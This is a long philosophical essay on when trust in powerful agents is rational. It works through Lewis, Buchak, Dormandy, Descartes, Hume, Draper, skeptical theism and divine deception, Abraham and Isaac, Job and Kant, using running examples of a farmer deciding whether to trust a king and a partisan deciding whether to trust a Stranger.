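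His argument begins with cases in which we ask others to trust us. To free a dog from a trap, we may have to push its paw further in. To get a thorn out of a child's finger, we have to hurt the finger more. A frightened climber may have to move up to a more exposed ledge to get down safely. In each case the one who needs help must trust us against the evidence of the senses, and nobody thinks that stupid. If God exists and understands our needs far better than we do, then we are in the dog's position, with an even larger gap in understanding. We should therefore expect many of God's actions to look unkind or unwise, and trust him anyway.

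Lewis saw how a deceiver could use this. The man who frees the dog may be planning to vivisect it. In another example, a man of noble bearing orders the audience in a burning theatre back to their seats. They obey and burn to death, while he leaves by the stage door. Lewis admitted that a true friend's demand for confidence is "exactly the same that a confidence trickster would make", and that if the belief is a delusion, a believer who is ready for contrary evidence cannot be cured of it.

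The advice to expect bad appearances can't be evidence that the adviser is good, because a bad adviser would give it too. It can only protect confidence that already has good grounds. Lewis more or less accepts this, since he allows his opponents to dispute the original grounds. He also says that Christians seem to have some direct acquaintance with God, as the climber has with his rescuer's face and voice, but the theatre audience had a face and voice to go on too.

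The rescues also differ from the religious case in how soon the truth comes out. An adult who tells a child that the finger will hurt more for a moment and then stop hurting has made a prediction that could fail within the minute. A trickster who made such predictions would soon be found out, but he could safely ask for faith "no matter what happens", as the Stranger does, or give a general warning like the one that God's actions will often seem unkind. Similarly, if the king tells the farmer that he will need extra troops until the harvest and will then send them home, the farmer can check after the harvest, whereas subjects learn nothing about a king who says only that they will not always understand him.

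Lewis had another reason for trusting beyond the evidence, which is that friendship seems to require it. If a scientist begins to doubt his wife's fidelity, Lewis says, his colleagues would not advise him to start a series of experiments at once, though Lewis grants that the evidence may become so strong that it would be foolish to disbelieve it. We also feel differently about friends who believed in us all along than about those who waited until a court found us innocent. This is true, but it applies to people who already have some claim on each other. A woman who has prayed all her life may think of God as a friend, but the farmer has never met the king, so he does the king no wrong by waiting for proof.

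### Acting without believing

The partisan says outright that the Stranger is on his side. He could instead have admitted that he no longer knew what to believe but would go on following orders. McKaughan (2013), in *Authentic faith and acknowledged risk*, argues that religious faith can take this weaker form and describes two versions of it.

In what he calls trusting acceptance, a person decides to treat a claim as true in her reasoning and conduct, whether or not she feels that it is true. We do this outside religion too. A ship's captain hears a sailor shout that there is a reef ahead. The sailor is unreliable and fond of practical jokes, so the captain doesn't believe him, but he turns the ship anyway. A person can also believe a claim without acting on it. A man who believes that his gun is unloaded should still refuse to point it at someone he loves and pull the trigger for a small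 sum of money, because so much is at stake.

The other version, hopeful affirmation, requires even less evidence. To hope for something, a person must want it and not think it impossible. Hope need not lead to action, since people who hope to win the lottery don't usually spend the money beforehand. But someone can also build a life around a hope, as in McKaughan's example of Penelope, who waits twenty years for Odysseus to come home. Suppose the reports of his death make it unreasonable for her to believe he is alive, but aren't strong enough that she must believe he is dead. She knows the risk and chooses to wait, and McKaughan finds nothing irrational in this.

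These accounts avoid much of Lewis's difficulty, because Penelope has no need to explain away the reports. But she must still decide whether what she hopes for is worth what she gives up while waiting. McKaughan describes an imaginary woman, Femia, who thinks Christianity a long shot but loves the figure of Jesus and decides to live as a Christian. She finds comfort and fellowship, and she helps the poor. Most of this is worth having even if there is no God. But if the Stranger is a police agent, the partisan who follows his orders does no good and gets people killed. A farmer who hands over his sons and his grain to a bad king has no comparable benefit either. Acting without belief is easiest to defend when the life it leads to would be good even if the hope were false.

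McKaughan and Howard-Snyder, in *How Does Trust Relate to Faith?*, add that faith has to be resilient. On their theory, to have faith in someone for something is to be disposed to rely on her for it, and to keep relying on her when difficulties arise, because one has a positive stance towards her coming through. That stance requires wanting her to come through, or something similar, together with a state such as belief, hope or enough confidence. Their main example is Mother Teresa, who vowed to serve God in the poorest of the poor and kept her vow through some five decades of feeling that he was absent and often doubting that he existed. She described her condition as living by faith without believing.

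They think that trust, unlike faith, need not be resilient. If a stranger's directions start to look wrong, for example, we ask someone else. They also say that people can be too resilient and fail to give up when they should, though their theory doesn't cover when that is.

Fischer (2024), in *Faith, Trust, and Proportionate Resilience*, replies that they have picked cases in which people trust very little. She suggests that trust is resilient too, and that how resilient it is depends on its strength and on what is at stake. Suppose I trust a friend strongly. I will ignore gossip about her when the matter is fairly minor, but if I have told her a secret that could ruin me, I may take even a small sign of indiscretion seriously. Fischer offers this as a description of how trust works, but it would also be good advice. The most is at stake with powerful agents, so even strong trust in them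 should give way fairly easily. Fischer points out, however, that valuing a relationship can make people slower to give up. That may explain Mother Teresa, for whom the relationship with God was the thing most worth keeping, but it gives the farmer no reason to be slow.

### When to stop looking

In the Gospel, the apostle Thomas refuses to believe that Jesus has risen from the dead until he can touch the wounds. Lewis took Jesus to be rebuking Thomas for suspecting a man he already knew well. KNKX's *Can Faith Ever Be Rational* (2013) explains that, on the philosopher Lara Buchak's account, Thomas lacks faith because he wants to check. In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (2011), Buchak argues that faith in a claim requires a person to stop looking for further evidence and act as if the claim were true. It does not require believing the claim more strongly than the evidence supports.

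This looks irrational because of a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. If evidence is free, a person who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at it before she chooses, and she may expect to do better.

An example with invented numbers shows how losses from delay change this. The farmer is 90 per cent sure that the king is good. Supporting a good king would gain him 10, supporting a bad one would lose him 50, and supporting neither would leave him at 0. If he decides now, support is worth 9 minus 5, which is 4. If he could first find out for certain whether the king is good, he would support only a good king, and his prospects would be worth 9. The inquiry is therefore worth 5. If the enemy will cross the border while he inquires, and he would lose more than 5 as a result, he should support the king now. Buchak similarly concludes that, on the standard theory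 of rational choice, faith can be rational when gathering more evidence or postponing the decision would itself cause a loss.

But if a bad king could do 80 units of harm instead of 50, immediate support would be worth only 1, and the inquiry would be worth 8. If he could do more than 90, the farmer should refuse him unless an inquiry came out in his favour. So the more harm an agent can do, the more harmful delay has to be before it makes sense to stop inquiring. A king who wants support can also make delay seem more harmful by exaggerating the danger at the border, so the farmer should probably check that danger first.

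Buchak also argues that on a more permissive theory of rational choice, faith can be rational even when getting further evidence takes no time, effort or money. This view is appealing because evidence can mislead, and someone who asks enough people about a loyal friend will eventually hear something bad. But someone who trusts a powerful agent also risks staying loyal to the wrong one, and avoiding all inquiry does not reduce that risk.

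In *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence*, Buchak (2017) defends keeping a commitment after contrary evidence turns up. People who couldn't do this would abandon long, risky projects that they have good reason to finish. A farmer draining a marsh over ten years will have seasons in which the plan looks hopeless, and if he gave up in the first of them, he would never drain the marsh. Supporting a king through a long war may be similar, except that the farmer can always stop digging, whereas a king with permanent powers can continue the war after his subjects have lost faith in it.

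If the partisan asks too many questions about the Stranger, the police may hear of it and shoot him. That is a serious reason not to ask, although a police agent would also want him to believe this. But the danger is no reason to avoid thinking about what he already knows.

Dormandy, in *Rational Faith*, makes a similar distinction between taking a risk and misjudging it. Dormandy rejects some writers' view that trust is rational only if the truster has enough evidence to believe that the other person will come through. Suppose your aunt is dying in a country hospice, the only taxi driver is in quarantine, and the one person who could fetch you from the station has often let you down. It may be rational to trust him simply because there is a chance that he will turn up. Whether it is rational depends on whether you respect your evidence about how valuable the outcome is and how likely trusting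 him, or doing anything else, is to bring it about.

The farmer may be in this position if the enemy is close and nobody else can lead an army. Some philosophers would say that he is then only relying on the king, not trusting him, since he has no real choice. Either way, he can support the king even if he thinks he will probably regret it.

Dormandy objects to making oneself think well of the person one trusts, which she calls self-gaslighting. Someone whose partner treats him badly may tell himself that she is having a bad day, or that he must have provoked her, and in extreme cases he may whitewash abuse. The partisan's remark that the Stranger knows best sounds uncomfortably like this. He would do better to say that the arrests look terrible and that he is going to follow the Stranger anyway, because then he could at least notice when the risk becomes too great.

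### Stories with known endings

Most of the evidence in this debate consists of invented cases. One convincing case is enough to refute a general rule. For example, if it is rational to wait at the station for an unreliable driver, then rational trust does not always require believing that other people will do what they are trusted to do. But invented cases cannot show how often mysterious strangers turn out to be resistance leaders, however many cases there are.

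The cases may also mislead us about when trust is reasonable, because we often know or guess how the story ends. Odysseus comes home, and the climber gets off the mountain. Mitchell never says whose side the Stranger is on, but since he is defending Christian faith, a reader may assume that the man is what he claims to be. Suppose the story ended with the partisan dying in a police cell, where he learned that the Stranger had been a police agent all along. Many readers who had admired the partisan would think him a fool. But he would have trusted the Stranger on the same evidence, so his trust would have been just as justified, even though the Stranger didn't deserve it.

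Even readers who ignore the ending will disagree about how long trust stays reasonable, partly because their values differ. McKaughan allows that we might come to see Penelope as pitiable, or even foolish. Someone who admires loyalty above most things will think it reasonable for her to wait longer than someone who thinks of the other life she could have had. People probably agree more about how much the harm to the partisan's neighbours matters, since they are the ones going to prison, and would give him less time than they would give Penelope.

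### Moral reasons to trust

Trust can sometimes do good even if it is likely to be disappointed. Parents may trust a teenager in the hope of making him trustworthy. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and H. J. N. Horsburgh discussed it in 1960. Dormandy describes someone who accepts a lift from an unreliable friend to help him become more reliable. If he comes, he will have been encouraged, and if he doesn't, they can talk about it gently. She argues that such trust can be rational even when the truster is certain the friend will not come, if it is likely enough to improve him. Victoria McGeer has emphasised the role of hope. People who see that others have hopes for them may begin to see themselves in the same way and try to live up to those hopes.

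Therapeutic trust works best when the truster can bear to lose what he is risking and the other person cares what he thinks. Someone whose friend fails to turn up can take the bus. If the farmer tries to improve the king by trusting him with an army and fails, the king still has the army. The king may also not care what a farmer thinks of him, though some kings do want to be loved. A parliament that hoped to improve him could grant him a small tax for one season, which the country could survive losing, and see whether he gave it up on time. The idea doesn't obviously apply to God, since a perfectly good god needs no improvement and it is hard to believe that trusting an evil one could reform him.

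Ryan Preston-Roedder defends faith in humanity, by which he means a kind of faith in people's decency, as an important moral virtue, though he accepts that it can lead people to make somewhat irrational judgements. Such faith is attractive in a neighbour or a teacher because people suffer when others think badly of them without good reason, and they often behave better when others expect them to. Perhaps the king should also have some benefit of the doubt, since he is human too, but someone can think that nearly everyone is decent and still think that few people would remain decent with an army and no parliament. The farmer's faith in humanity should also extend to everyone else in the kingdom, including the members of parliament who want to keep their control over the king. And it gives no direct support to trust in an agent that is not human.

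Jason D'Cruz bases his case for what he calls humble trust on the harm that distrust can do. People often distrust others who have done nothing to deserve it, such as members of a despised group. This distrust insults them and shuts them out, and it can make them behave in ways that seem to confirm it. He therefore concludes that we should be less sure of our own feelings of trust and distrust, and more curious about who might respond well if we trusted them.

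Misjudging a poor man who is looking for work mostly harms him, whereas wrongly trusting a king who asks for an army mostly harms his subjects. Distrust may also make a king crueller, if he thinks his subjects are plotting against him. That gives the farmer a reason to be polite and to explain that he would want the same limits on any king, but not much of a reason to give up the limits. Humility about one's feelings does not always favour trust either. The partisan has reason to wonder whether his friends are judging the Stranger too quickly by his uniform, but he has just as much reason to wonder why one night's conversation impressed him so deeply.

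## Trusting a god whose goodness is in doubt

The woman whose child died has no assurance, since nobody can check or restrain an almighty god. Any confidence she has must rest on the god's goodness, so proof of that goodness would help her a great deal.

### Descartes's guarantee

René Descartes tried to prove something close to this, for reasons that had little to do with suffering. In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) he sets out to find beliefs that he cannot doubt. Even if he is dreaming, two and three make five, but an all-powerful god could make him go wrong every time he adds them. He then imagines, in place of the god, a malicious demon that uses all its power and cunning to deceive him. He can still be sure that he exists, because otherwise there would be nobody to deceive, but he can be sure of little else. He admits in the Third Meditation that he has no grounds for thinking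 God deceitful, and calls the doubt "very slight, and, so to speak, metaphysical". But he thinks he can't be certain of anything until he knows whether there is a God and whether God can deceive.

Descartes begins his proof with an idea he finds in his own mind, that of an infinite and perfect being. He assumes that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents. Since he is finite and full of doubts, he could not have produced this idea himself, so a perfect being must exist and have given it to him. Wanting to deceive is a sign of malice or weakness, and a perfect being has neither, so God is no deceiver. He concludes that he will not go wrong if he accepts only what he perceives clearly and distinctly, because otherwise God would have given him a mind that misled him even when he used it properly. By the end of the Fifth Meditation, he holds that the certainty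 of all knowledge depends on knowing the true God.

Antoine Arnauld, a theologian who read the book before publication, pointed out that the argument looks circular. Descartes trusts his clear and distinct perceptions because God is no deceiver, but he knows that God is no deceiver only because he perceives it clearly and distinctly. Descartes replied that he can be certain of something without God's guarantee while he is attending to it, because at that moment he cannot doubt it. He needs the guarantee only for conclusions that he remembers proving. Scholars still disagree about whether this reply works. It may explain how a person could come to feel certain, but a powerful enough deceiver could presumably make a bad proof impossible to doubt, so someone who suspects that their mind has been tampered with can't rule it out by using that mind.

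Another objection, from a set that Marin Mersenne collected, challenges the premise about malice and weakness. Doctors deceive their patients and fathers their children, often for their own good, so God might do the same. In the Bible, God has a prophet tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, and then spares it. Descartes answered that he did not object to the view that God could speak such untruths through prophets, as long as the untruths involved no malice. So even if his proof succeeds, it shows only that our basic powers of reasoning can be trusted. God might still tell us particular things that are false, and the proof does not imply that God would save a sick child.

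### What "good" has to mean

Even if the woman learned for certain that her god was good, what she could expect of it would depend on what "good" meant. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. For a single god, the question is whether God wills things because they are good, or whether they are good because God wills them.

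If God's will makes things good, then calling God good only means that God does what he wills, which would also be true of a cruel god. Leibniz objected to this view in his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686). He asked why we should praise God for what he has done if he would have deserved the same praise for doing the opposite, and he compared the view to a tyrant's idea that justice is whatever pleases the strongest. Descartes believed that God's free decision settles what is good, and even what is true in mathematics, so it is hard to see how he could also be confident that deceiving people would be a fault in God.

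In the 1970s, Robert Adams suggested a compromise in which an act is wrong if it goes against the commands of a loving God. If God commanded cruelty for its own sake, it would not be wrong to disobey. On this theory, the woman can expect God to want her child to live unless something stands in the way, because a loving god would want that. But the theory supports this expectation by requiring God to be loving, and God's commands don't determine what counts as loving.

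If God instead wills things because they are good, there is a standard that God could fail to meet. Some believers dislike this because it seems to place something above God. But someone deciding whether to trust God needs such a standard, since without one there is nothing for her to trust God to do.

Henry Mansel argued that God's goodness may differ in kind from human goodness, so we can't object when God's acts look wrong to us. John Stuart Mill replied in 1865 that he would call no being good who was not good in the sense he meant when he spoke of other people, and that if such a being could send him to hell for refusing, "to hell I will go". Mill also argued that if God's goodness is not the kind we know, we have no reason to think that God tells the truth, so anyone who believes a revelation has already assumed that God is good in the way that the best people are, only more so.

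A being that is good in this ordinary sense may still baffle us, as the man who frees the dog in Lewis's example baffles the dog. So a priest who wants to comfort the woman would do better to tell her that divine goodness is the same as ours, rather than a different thing, and that God knows something about her child's death that she does not.

### What the world suggests

A person who can't prove that a god is good might still try to infer it from the world. In David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Philo considers whether the first causes of the universe are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, both good and malicious, or neither. He thinks the mixture of happiness and misery in the world counts against the first two hypotheses. The steadiness of the world's laws counts against the third, because we would expect less steady laws if good and evil powers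 were fighting over the world. He concludes that the first causes probably care no more about good and evil than about heat and cold.

Philo admits that someone already convinced of God's goodness could reconcile it with this misery. He denies only that we could infer that goodness from what we see. The woman has believed in her god's goodness all her life, so she may not need to infer it. But then her trust depends on whatever first convinced her, as the partisan's trust in the Stranger depended on a single night.

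Paul Draper developed Philo's last hypothesis into a more exact argument in 1989. According to his hypothesis of indifference, neither the nature nor the condition of sentient beings on earth results from kind or malevolent acts by nonhuman persons. He compares how well this hypothesis and theism predict the facts about pain and pleasure. Both feelings mostly help animals survive and reproduce. A burn hurts, so we pull our hand away, and food tastes better when we are hungry. This is what we should expect if nobody designed our feelings for our benefit. A good god might use pain in this way too, but would also have moral reasons to make exceptions, for example by sparing a fawn the pain of burns from which it is certain to die. Since we don't seem to find such exceptions, Draper thinks the facts are much more probable on the hypothesis of indifference than on theism.

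If he is right, the woman has nobody to trust or distrust. She can rely on nature's regularity, but feeling betrayed by it would be like feeling betrayed by the shelf that broke the vase.

In his evil-god challenge, Stephen Law (2010) asks us to imagine a god who is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly evil. Most people think it absurd to believe in such a god, because the world contains far too much love and laughter. But a believer in the evil god could explain these away in the same ways that theists explain suffering. Perhaps the evil god gave us free will because freely chosen cruelty is worse than the mechanical kind, and has to put up with some kindness as a result. Perhaps it lets us love our children so that we will suffer more when they die. Law argues that if these explanations don't make belief in an evil god reasonable, similar ones can't make belief in a good god reasonable.

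Some theists reply that the two gods aren't symmetrical. Richard Swinburne, for instance, argued that a being who knew everything and had no irrational desires would always see what was best and do it. This depends on the disputed view that knowing something to be good gives even an almighty being enough reason to do it. A torturer, for example, may understand very well what his victim feels and still not be moved to stop.

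Hendricks (2018), in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge*, argues that the good things in the world do not make it unreasonable to believe in an evil god, and that Law has therefore given no reason to reject a good one. He also thinks the challenge tacitly assumes that skeptical theism is false. This may succeed as a defence of theism, but it would be little comfort to the woman. She wants to know which kind of god she has been praying to, and if Hendricks is right, she can't rule out the evil one by remembering how happy she was with her child.

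### Reasons that we might not see

The modern debate about skeptical theism began in 1979, when William Rowe described a fawn trapped in a forest fire. We can think of nothing that would justify God in letting it suffer, so Rowe inferred that probably nothing does. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that God's wisdom may exceed ours as much as an adult's exceeds a month-old baby's. If God had a reason, we probably wouldn't see it, so our not seeing one is only weak evidence that there is none.

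In *The Father of Lies?*, Hudson (2014) illustrates the point with pest-control teams checking a garden for rabbits. A team that sits beside the garden for twenty minutes, mostly eating lunch, cannot sensibly report that there are none. A team that searches 60 per cent of it has much better grounds for saying so, unless the rest is under a tarpaulin too heavy to lift, where a rabbit would be likely to hide. Similarly, God's reasons may lie where we cannot look, or we may already have come across them without recognising them.

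This position is easy to overstate. Howard-Snyder (2009), in *Epistemic Humility, Arguments from Evil, and Moral Skepticism*, recommends only being in doubt about whether the goods familiar to us are a fair sample of all the goods that exist. Being in doubt about something is different from doubting it. He is in doubt about whether a certain park has an odd number of Douglas firs, but he isn't inclined to think the number is even. Similarly, a skeptical theist need not say that God probably has a reason for the fawn's suffering, and an atheist could accept the whole position. Howard-Snyder also thinks it undermines Draper's argument, which in his view tacitly depends on the same inference as Rowe's. Draper denies this because he only compares two hypotheses. But the comparison requires some idea of how a good god would distribute pain, and a skeptical theist may say we have none.

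Critics object that skeptical theists should be unsure whether to prevent terrible things, since God may have a reason for allowing them. McBrayer and Swenson (2012) answer with the example of a stray dog. You don't know whether it is lost or knows its way home, but since it may be lost, you catch it and ring the number on its collar. Likewise, a person who isn't certain that an evil has a good reason behind it still has a reason to stop it.

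### Whether a good god would tell the truth

Erik Wielenberg argued in 2010 that skeptical theists should be just as cautious about what God says. Lying is usually wrong, but most people think a serious enough reason, such as saving a life, can justify it. A perfectly good god might therefore lie for such a reason. Suppose God has told us there is life after death. We can't think of anything that would justify God in lying about this. But if our failure to think of a reason isn't evidence that there is none when a fawn burns to death, it isn't evidence here either. So for all we know, God has a good reason to lie, and we can't know that there is life after death just because God said so. Skeptical theists must either accept this conclusion or admit that failing to see a reason is some evidence that there isn't one, and so give up their answer to Rowe.

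Hudson explicitly grants that God exists, knows everything and is perfectly good, and that we have understood God's words correctly. Even so, Hudson thinks we can't trust those words without reservation. From God's goodness alone we can infer only that he will do what is best, and we don't know whether telling the truth is best.

Aaron Segal was among the first to reply, and he and others have argued that a carefully stated skeptical theism claims too little to have this result. One can say that the goods we know of may be unrepresentative without saying that God is at all likely to have a reason to lie, or that we have no other grounds for thinking God honest.

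McBrayer and Swenson accept that God may be lying to us but deny that this matters much. Other people have lied to us, and we often can't tell when they are lying, but it is still reasonable to believe most of what they say. McBrayer and Swenson think the same is true of God. A few pages earlier, however, they say that their scepticism about God's intentions doesn't extend to other people's, because we have long experience of how human beings behave. They quote Hume's remark that reasoning from such experience does not apply to a being so remote from us. That seems right, but it makes our experience of human honesty a poor reason for believing God.

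Hudson, who is a Christian and a skeptical theist, would like this reply to work. His example is a drink that his friend Michael Rea once handed him before Hudson gave a talk. Hudson asked whether it was rum and coke. Rea knew that Hudson tends to drink quickly when he is nervous and wanted the talk to go well, so he had a good reason to give him plain coke and lie about it. Rea told the truth, and it seems that Hudson then knew what he was drinking. But Hudson resembles Rea, knows most of what Rea knew about the situation, and can judge fairly well what would happen if he drank too much, whereas he has no idea what is at stake for the universe if God tells people the truth.

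Hudson considers two other replies. The first is that God can never lie, but he thinks it would be odd if killing in self-defence were permissible and lying to save the same lives were not. A believer also can't settle the matter by quoting scripture, since that would be like asking a suspected liar whether he is lying. The second reply is that God might tell small lies but would never deceive us about something as important as the resurrection. But skeptical theists claim not to know whether goods they can't see outweigh the harm of such a deception, and they can't claim to know in this case just because their own hopes depend on it.

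*Positive skeptical theism and the problem of divine deception* (DePoe, 2017) defends God against a related charge of deception. Some theists think we should expect the world to seem full of pointless evil even though none of it is pointless, and Wielenberg objected that God would then be deceiving us. DePoe replies that a deceiver must both intend someone to believe something false and provide evidence that justifies believing it, and that God does neither. This may be a good answer about appearances, which people can misread by themselves, but it is less useful for statements, because someone who knowingly tells us something false normally wants us to believe it and gives us a reason to.

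The doubt may also spread beyond revelation. A god with a good enough reason to deceive us could do it through our memories and senses, so Hudson worries that a skeptical theist can't be sure that the world is old, or that he had eggs for breakfast. In *Sceptical theism and a lying God* (2014), Law examines the replies by Segal and by McBrayer and Swenson, and offers two new arguments for Wielenberg's conclusion. Elsewhere he has argued for the wider worry with a story about Olly, who owns a reality-projector. John Danaher thinks pessimists about artificial intelligence face a similar threat of runaway scepticism. In *Why Skeptical Theists are Not Involved in a Scenario of Olly-Style Deception*, Jonbäck responds by restricting skeptical theism to suffering and appealing to common sense about the rest. This would stop the doubt from spreading, but skeptical theists also tell us not to trust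 common sense when it suggests that nothing could justify letting a child die of a curable illness.

In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg (2025) changes his mind about the source of the problem and concedes that modest skeptical theism is harmless. His new argument begins with the amount of evil we can't explain. If the fawn's suffering were the only case, we could assume that God had a reason for that too. Since there is so much more, the best explanation, if God exists, is that we understand very little about why God does anything. We might still know what God wants in general, as a baby might know that her mother wants her to be healthy without understanding why she has to have an injection.

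Wielenberg adds that the Christian God has a record of deception about the future. In the Gospels, Jesus tells his disciples that their generation will not pass away before the end of the age, but that generation died and the age did not end. Jesus also correctly predicts that Peter will deny him. Wielenberg says we can't tell which of these predictions the promise of eternal life resembles. He compares God to a waiter who has poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons we don't understand. Such a waiter may not have poisoned our coffee, but we could no longer assume it was safe. Wielenberg thinks that God's past deceptions and our ignorance of the reasons for them would each be less serious alone. If we understood the reasons, we could often tell when they didn't apply, and if God had never deceived anyone, we could rely on that record.

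The claim about God's record is probably the easiest part to reject. Non-Christians usually think that Jesus was wrong about the end of the age, and many Christians interpret the passage differently, though Wielenberg finds their readings strained. But a clean record would not help as much as he suggests. We can check predictions about things like Peter's denial, but nobody alive can check the promise of eternal life. A god who meant to deceive us about that promise would have good reason to get the checkable predictions right, to win our trust.

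The woman could give up three-place trust in her god (trust that it will do some particular thing) and keep two-place trust. She would no longer trust it to heal the sick or keep any particular promise. She would trust only that it was good in Mill's ordinary sense and was doing what was best. The book of Job ends with something like this trust, since God answers Job without explaining his suffering. Such trust is coherent, and Wielenberg's argument does not count against it. But it gives her no reason to expect to see her child again, which may be what she most wanted to trust God for.

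### The command to kill Isaac

In Genesis, when God plans to destroy Sodom, Abraham asks whether the judge of all the earth will not do what is right, and bargains over how many good people it would take to save the city. A few chapters later, God tells him to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him as a burnt offering, and Abraham obeys without arguing. He ties the boy up and reaches for the knife, and then an angel stops him.

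In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Immanuel Kant says that Abraham should have refused the voice that commanded him to kill his son. Abraham should have replied that he was certain he ought not to kill his good son, but was not certain that the voice was God's and never could be, even if it rang down from heaven. Kant argues that nobody can learn through the senses that an infinite being is speaking, but that we can sometimes know the speaker is not God, because God would not command something contrary to the moral law. Kant did not think this impious, since he believed that morality itself gives us reason to believe in God.

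Thomas Aquinas held that killing Isaac would not have been murder, because God is the lord of life and death and may take a life through anyone he chooses. If so, God's command would have made the killing permissible, and Abraham could not have used the wrongness of the killing to show that the voice wasn't God's. But he would still have needed to know the voice was God's before he had this permission, and a demon that wanted Isaac dead would have claimed the same authority.

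Søren Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling* (1843), published under the name Johannes de Silentio, defends Abraham without making him easier to understand. Johannes contrasts him with Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon's act is terrible, but he does it for his people, and they can weep with him. Abraham has no such purpose. He is right to obey only if a person's duty to God can suspend ordinary ethics. Otherwise, he is a murderer. As he obeys, Abraham also believes that he will keep Isaac in this life, because God has promised him descendants through Isaac, although he can't see how the promise and the command could both stand.

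Johannes imagines a preacher who praises Abraham on Sunday for his willingness to sacrifice Isaac. A man in the congregation goes home meaning to sacrifice his own son, and the preacher rushes over to denounce him as a monster. Johannes thinks the preacher has not understood his own sermon. He insists that Abraham must love Isaac completely, which rules out a man who merely wants to be rid of his son. But a devoted father suffering from a delusion could love his son just as much. Since Abraham can't explain himself to anyone, his neighbours would have no way to tell the two men apart, and it isn't clear that Abraham would either.

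Kant's advice suggests a rule that does not require his certainty. A command is evidence against the commander's goodness if a good commander would be less likely to give it than a bad one or an impostor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Abraham begins 99 per cent sure that the voice belongs to a good god. If a demon or a delusion were a thousand times more likely than a good god to demand a child's death, he should be only about 9 per cent sure after hearing the demand. He could resist this conclusion if he had started out much more confident, or if he thought good gods made such demands fairly often.

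Skeptical theists will find it hard to use this version of the rule. If they have no idea what reasons God might have for allowing a murder, they may have no idea how likely a good god is to command one. Kant's own version avoids the problem by starting from what Abraham may do. Howard-Snyder's view is compatible with this, because it concerns only what would justify God in permitting evils, not what would justify us. A believer can therefore admit she doesn't know why God allows murders and still refuse to commit one.

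Commands also reveal more about a ruler than permissions do. A ruler may allow something bad because he can't prevent it or has more urgent things to do, but when he orders it, he normally wants it to happen. An almighty god wouldn't need Abraham's help to kill Isaac, so the order could only be meant to affect Abraham or those who would later hear about him. Genesis gives roughly this explanation, describing the order as a test. But if it was a test, God let Abraham falsely believe for three days that God wanted Isaac dead.

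The farmer could learn more about the king from an order to burn the miller's house with the family inside than from ten years of mild rule. The king may say that he has reasons of state that he can't share. That excuse might be believable for a wartime order to burn an empty bridge, but it is much less believable here, and the farmer can see this before he lights the fire.

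## Whether trust needs a moral order behind it

The farmer can learn something about the king from the king's orders, but some philosophers and theologians think that trust also depends on what the universe is like. Their arguments share a form: we do trust, or have to; trust makes sense only if the universe is ordered toward the good; so we must suppose that it is. If they are right, a farmer who trusts his king is already assuming such an order, even if he has never thought about it.

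These writers often use "trust" to mean confidence that life has a point or that acting well isn't futile. Someone could have that confidence without trusting anyone in particular.

### When the order seems to fail

The Book of Job is about a man who is "perfect and upright" and very rich. Satan suggests to God that Job is good only because God rewards him for it. God lets Satan test this, and Job loses his children, servants and animals and breaks out in boils. His friends believe in a strict moral order, in which God rewards good people and punishes bad ones, so they conclude that Job must have done something terrible. Job knows that he hasn't. He complains for many chapters that God destroys the innocent along with the wicked, and he demands a hearing.

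In the King James Bible, Job says of God, "Though he slay me, yet will I trust in him". The Hebrew is uncertain, and some modern translations have Job say that he has no hope. On either reading, he keeps arguing with God, as people argue with someone who owes them an answer. He seems to have stopped believing that God runs the world justly, but he still seems, to some extent, to regard God as someone who could betray him.

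God finally speaks from a whirlwind and asks where Job was "when I laid the foundations of the earth". Theists sometimes make a similar point by comparing God to a chess master, whose best moves may look like blunders to a beginner. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies in *Problems of evil* that if we aren't sure whether the player is Garry Kasparov or a program that moves at random, moves that look bad are evidence that it's the program. Job at least learns that an agent is behind events. But God talks about the sea, the stars and the wild animals, which shows that he is powerful and competent but leaves open whether he is good. He then rebukes the friends and gives Job twice as many animals as before and ten more children, but he doesn't bring back the ten who died.

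Satan suggests that Job served God only because God reliably rewarded him. If so, Job had assurance rather than trust. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that trust needs a moral order, because people might have little need for trust if they could all see that order working.

When the Zhou kings overthrew China's Shang dynasty in the eleventh century BCE, they claimed that Heaven had taken its mandate to rule from a cruel king and given it to them. The farmer would most like to believe in this kind of moral order, because it applies to rulers. But some poems in the *Book of Odes*, which seem to date from when Zhou power was failing, accuse Heaven of neglecting its duty. One poet, like Job, still addresses the power he accuses, complaining that Heaven sends death and famine, lets the guilty go and ruins the innocent.

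According to the *Laozi*, Heaven and earth are not humane and treat all things as straw dogs, figures made for a sacrifice and thrown away afterwards. People could rely on such a Heaven, as a boatman relies on the current, but they could not feel betrayed by it. Yet a later chapter includes the saying that Heaven has no favourites but is always with the good person. The historian Sima Qian quoted this saying in about 100 BCE and wondered whether it was true, because Bo Yi and Shu Qi, two men famous for their integrity, had starved to death, while Robber Zhi, who killed innocent people every day, had died of old age.

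Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, thought Heaven's course was the same under good kings and bad ones. He advised people to work their fields and spend carefully, because then Heaven could not make them poor. In his view, people need regular seasons but have to provide justice themselves.

The mandate of Heaven would not have helped the farmer much even if it existed. Heaven might take generations to remove a bad dynasty. Any rebel who won could say that Heaven had chosen him, so the farmer would find out who had the mandate only after the fighting was over.

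### Kant's moral author and Fichte's moral order

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known argument from morality to a moral order, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). It has four premises.

1. Morality commands us to promote the highest good, which is a world where people are completely virtuous and as happy as they deserve to be.
2. We can have a duty to promote something only if it is possible.
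3. Nothing in nature makes happiness match virtue. The laws of nature take no account of what people deserve, and human beings are too weak to arrange the match themselves.
4. The match is therefore possible only if nature has a cause that knows what people deserve and has the power to bring it about.

Such a cause would be a moral author of the world, or God, so someone who accepts the duty has to assume that God exists. Kant argued similarly for life after death, because he thought becoming completely virtuous would take forever.

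Kant called the conclusion that God exists a postulate, not knowledge. By a postulate he meant a claim about what exists that we can't prove but may accept because it is inseparable from a moral law that binds us anyway. In an earlier book, he wrote that a person should say "I am morally certain" that there is a God, not "it is morally certain". He also denied that anyone has a duty to believe that God exists.

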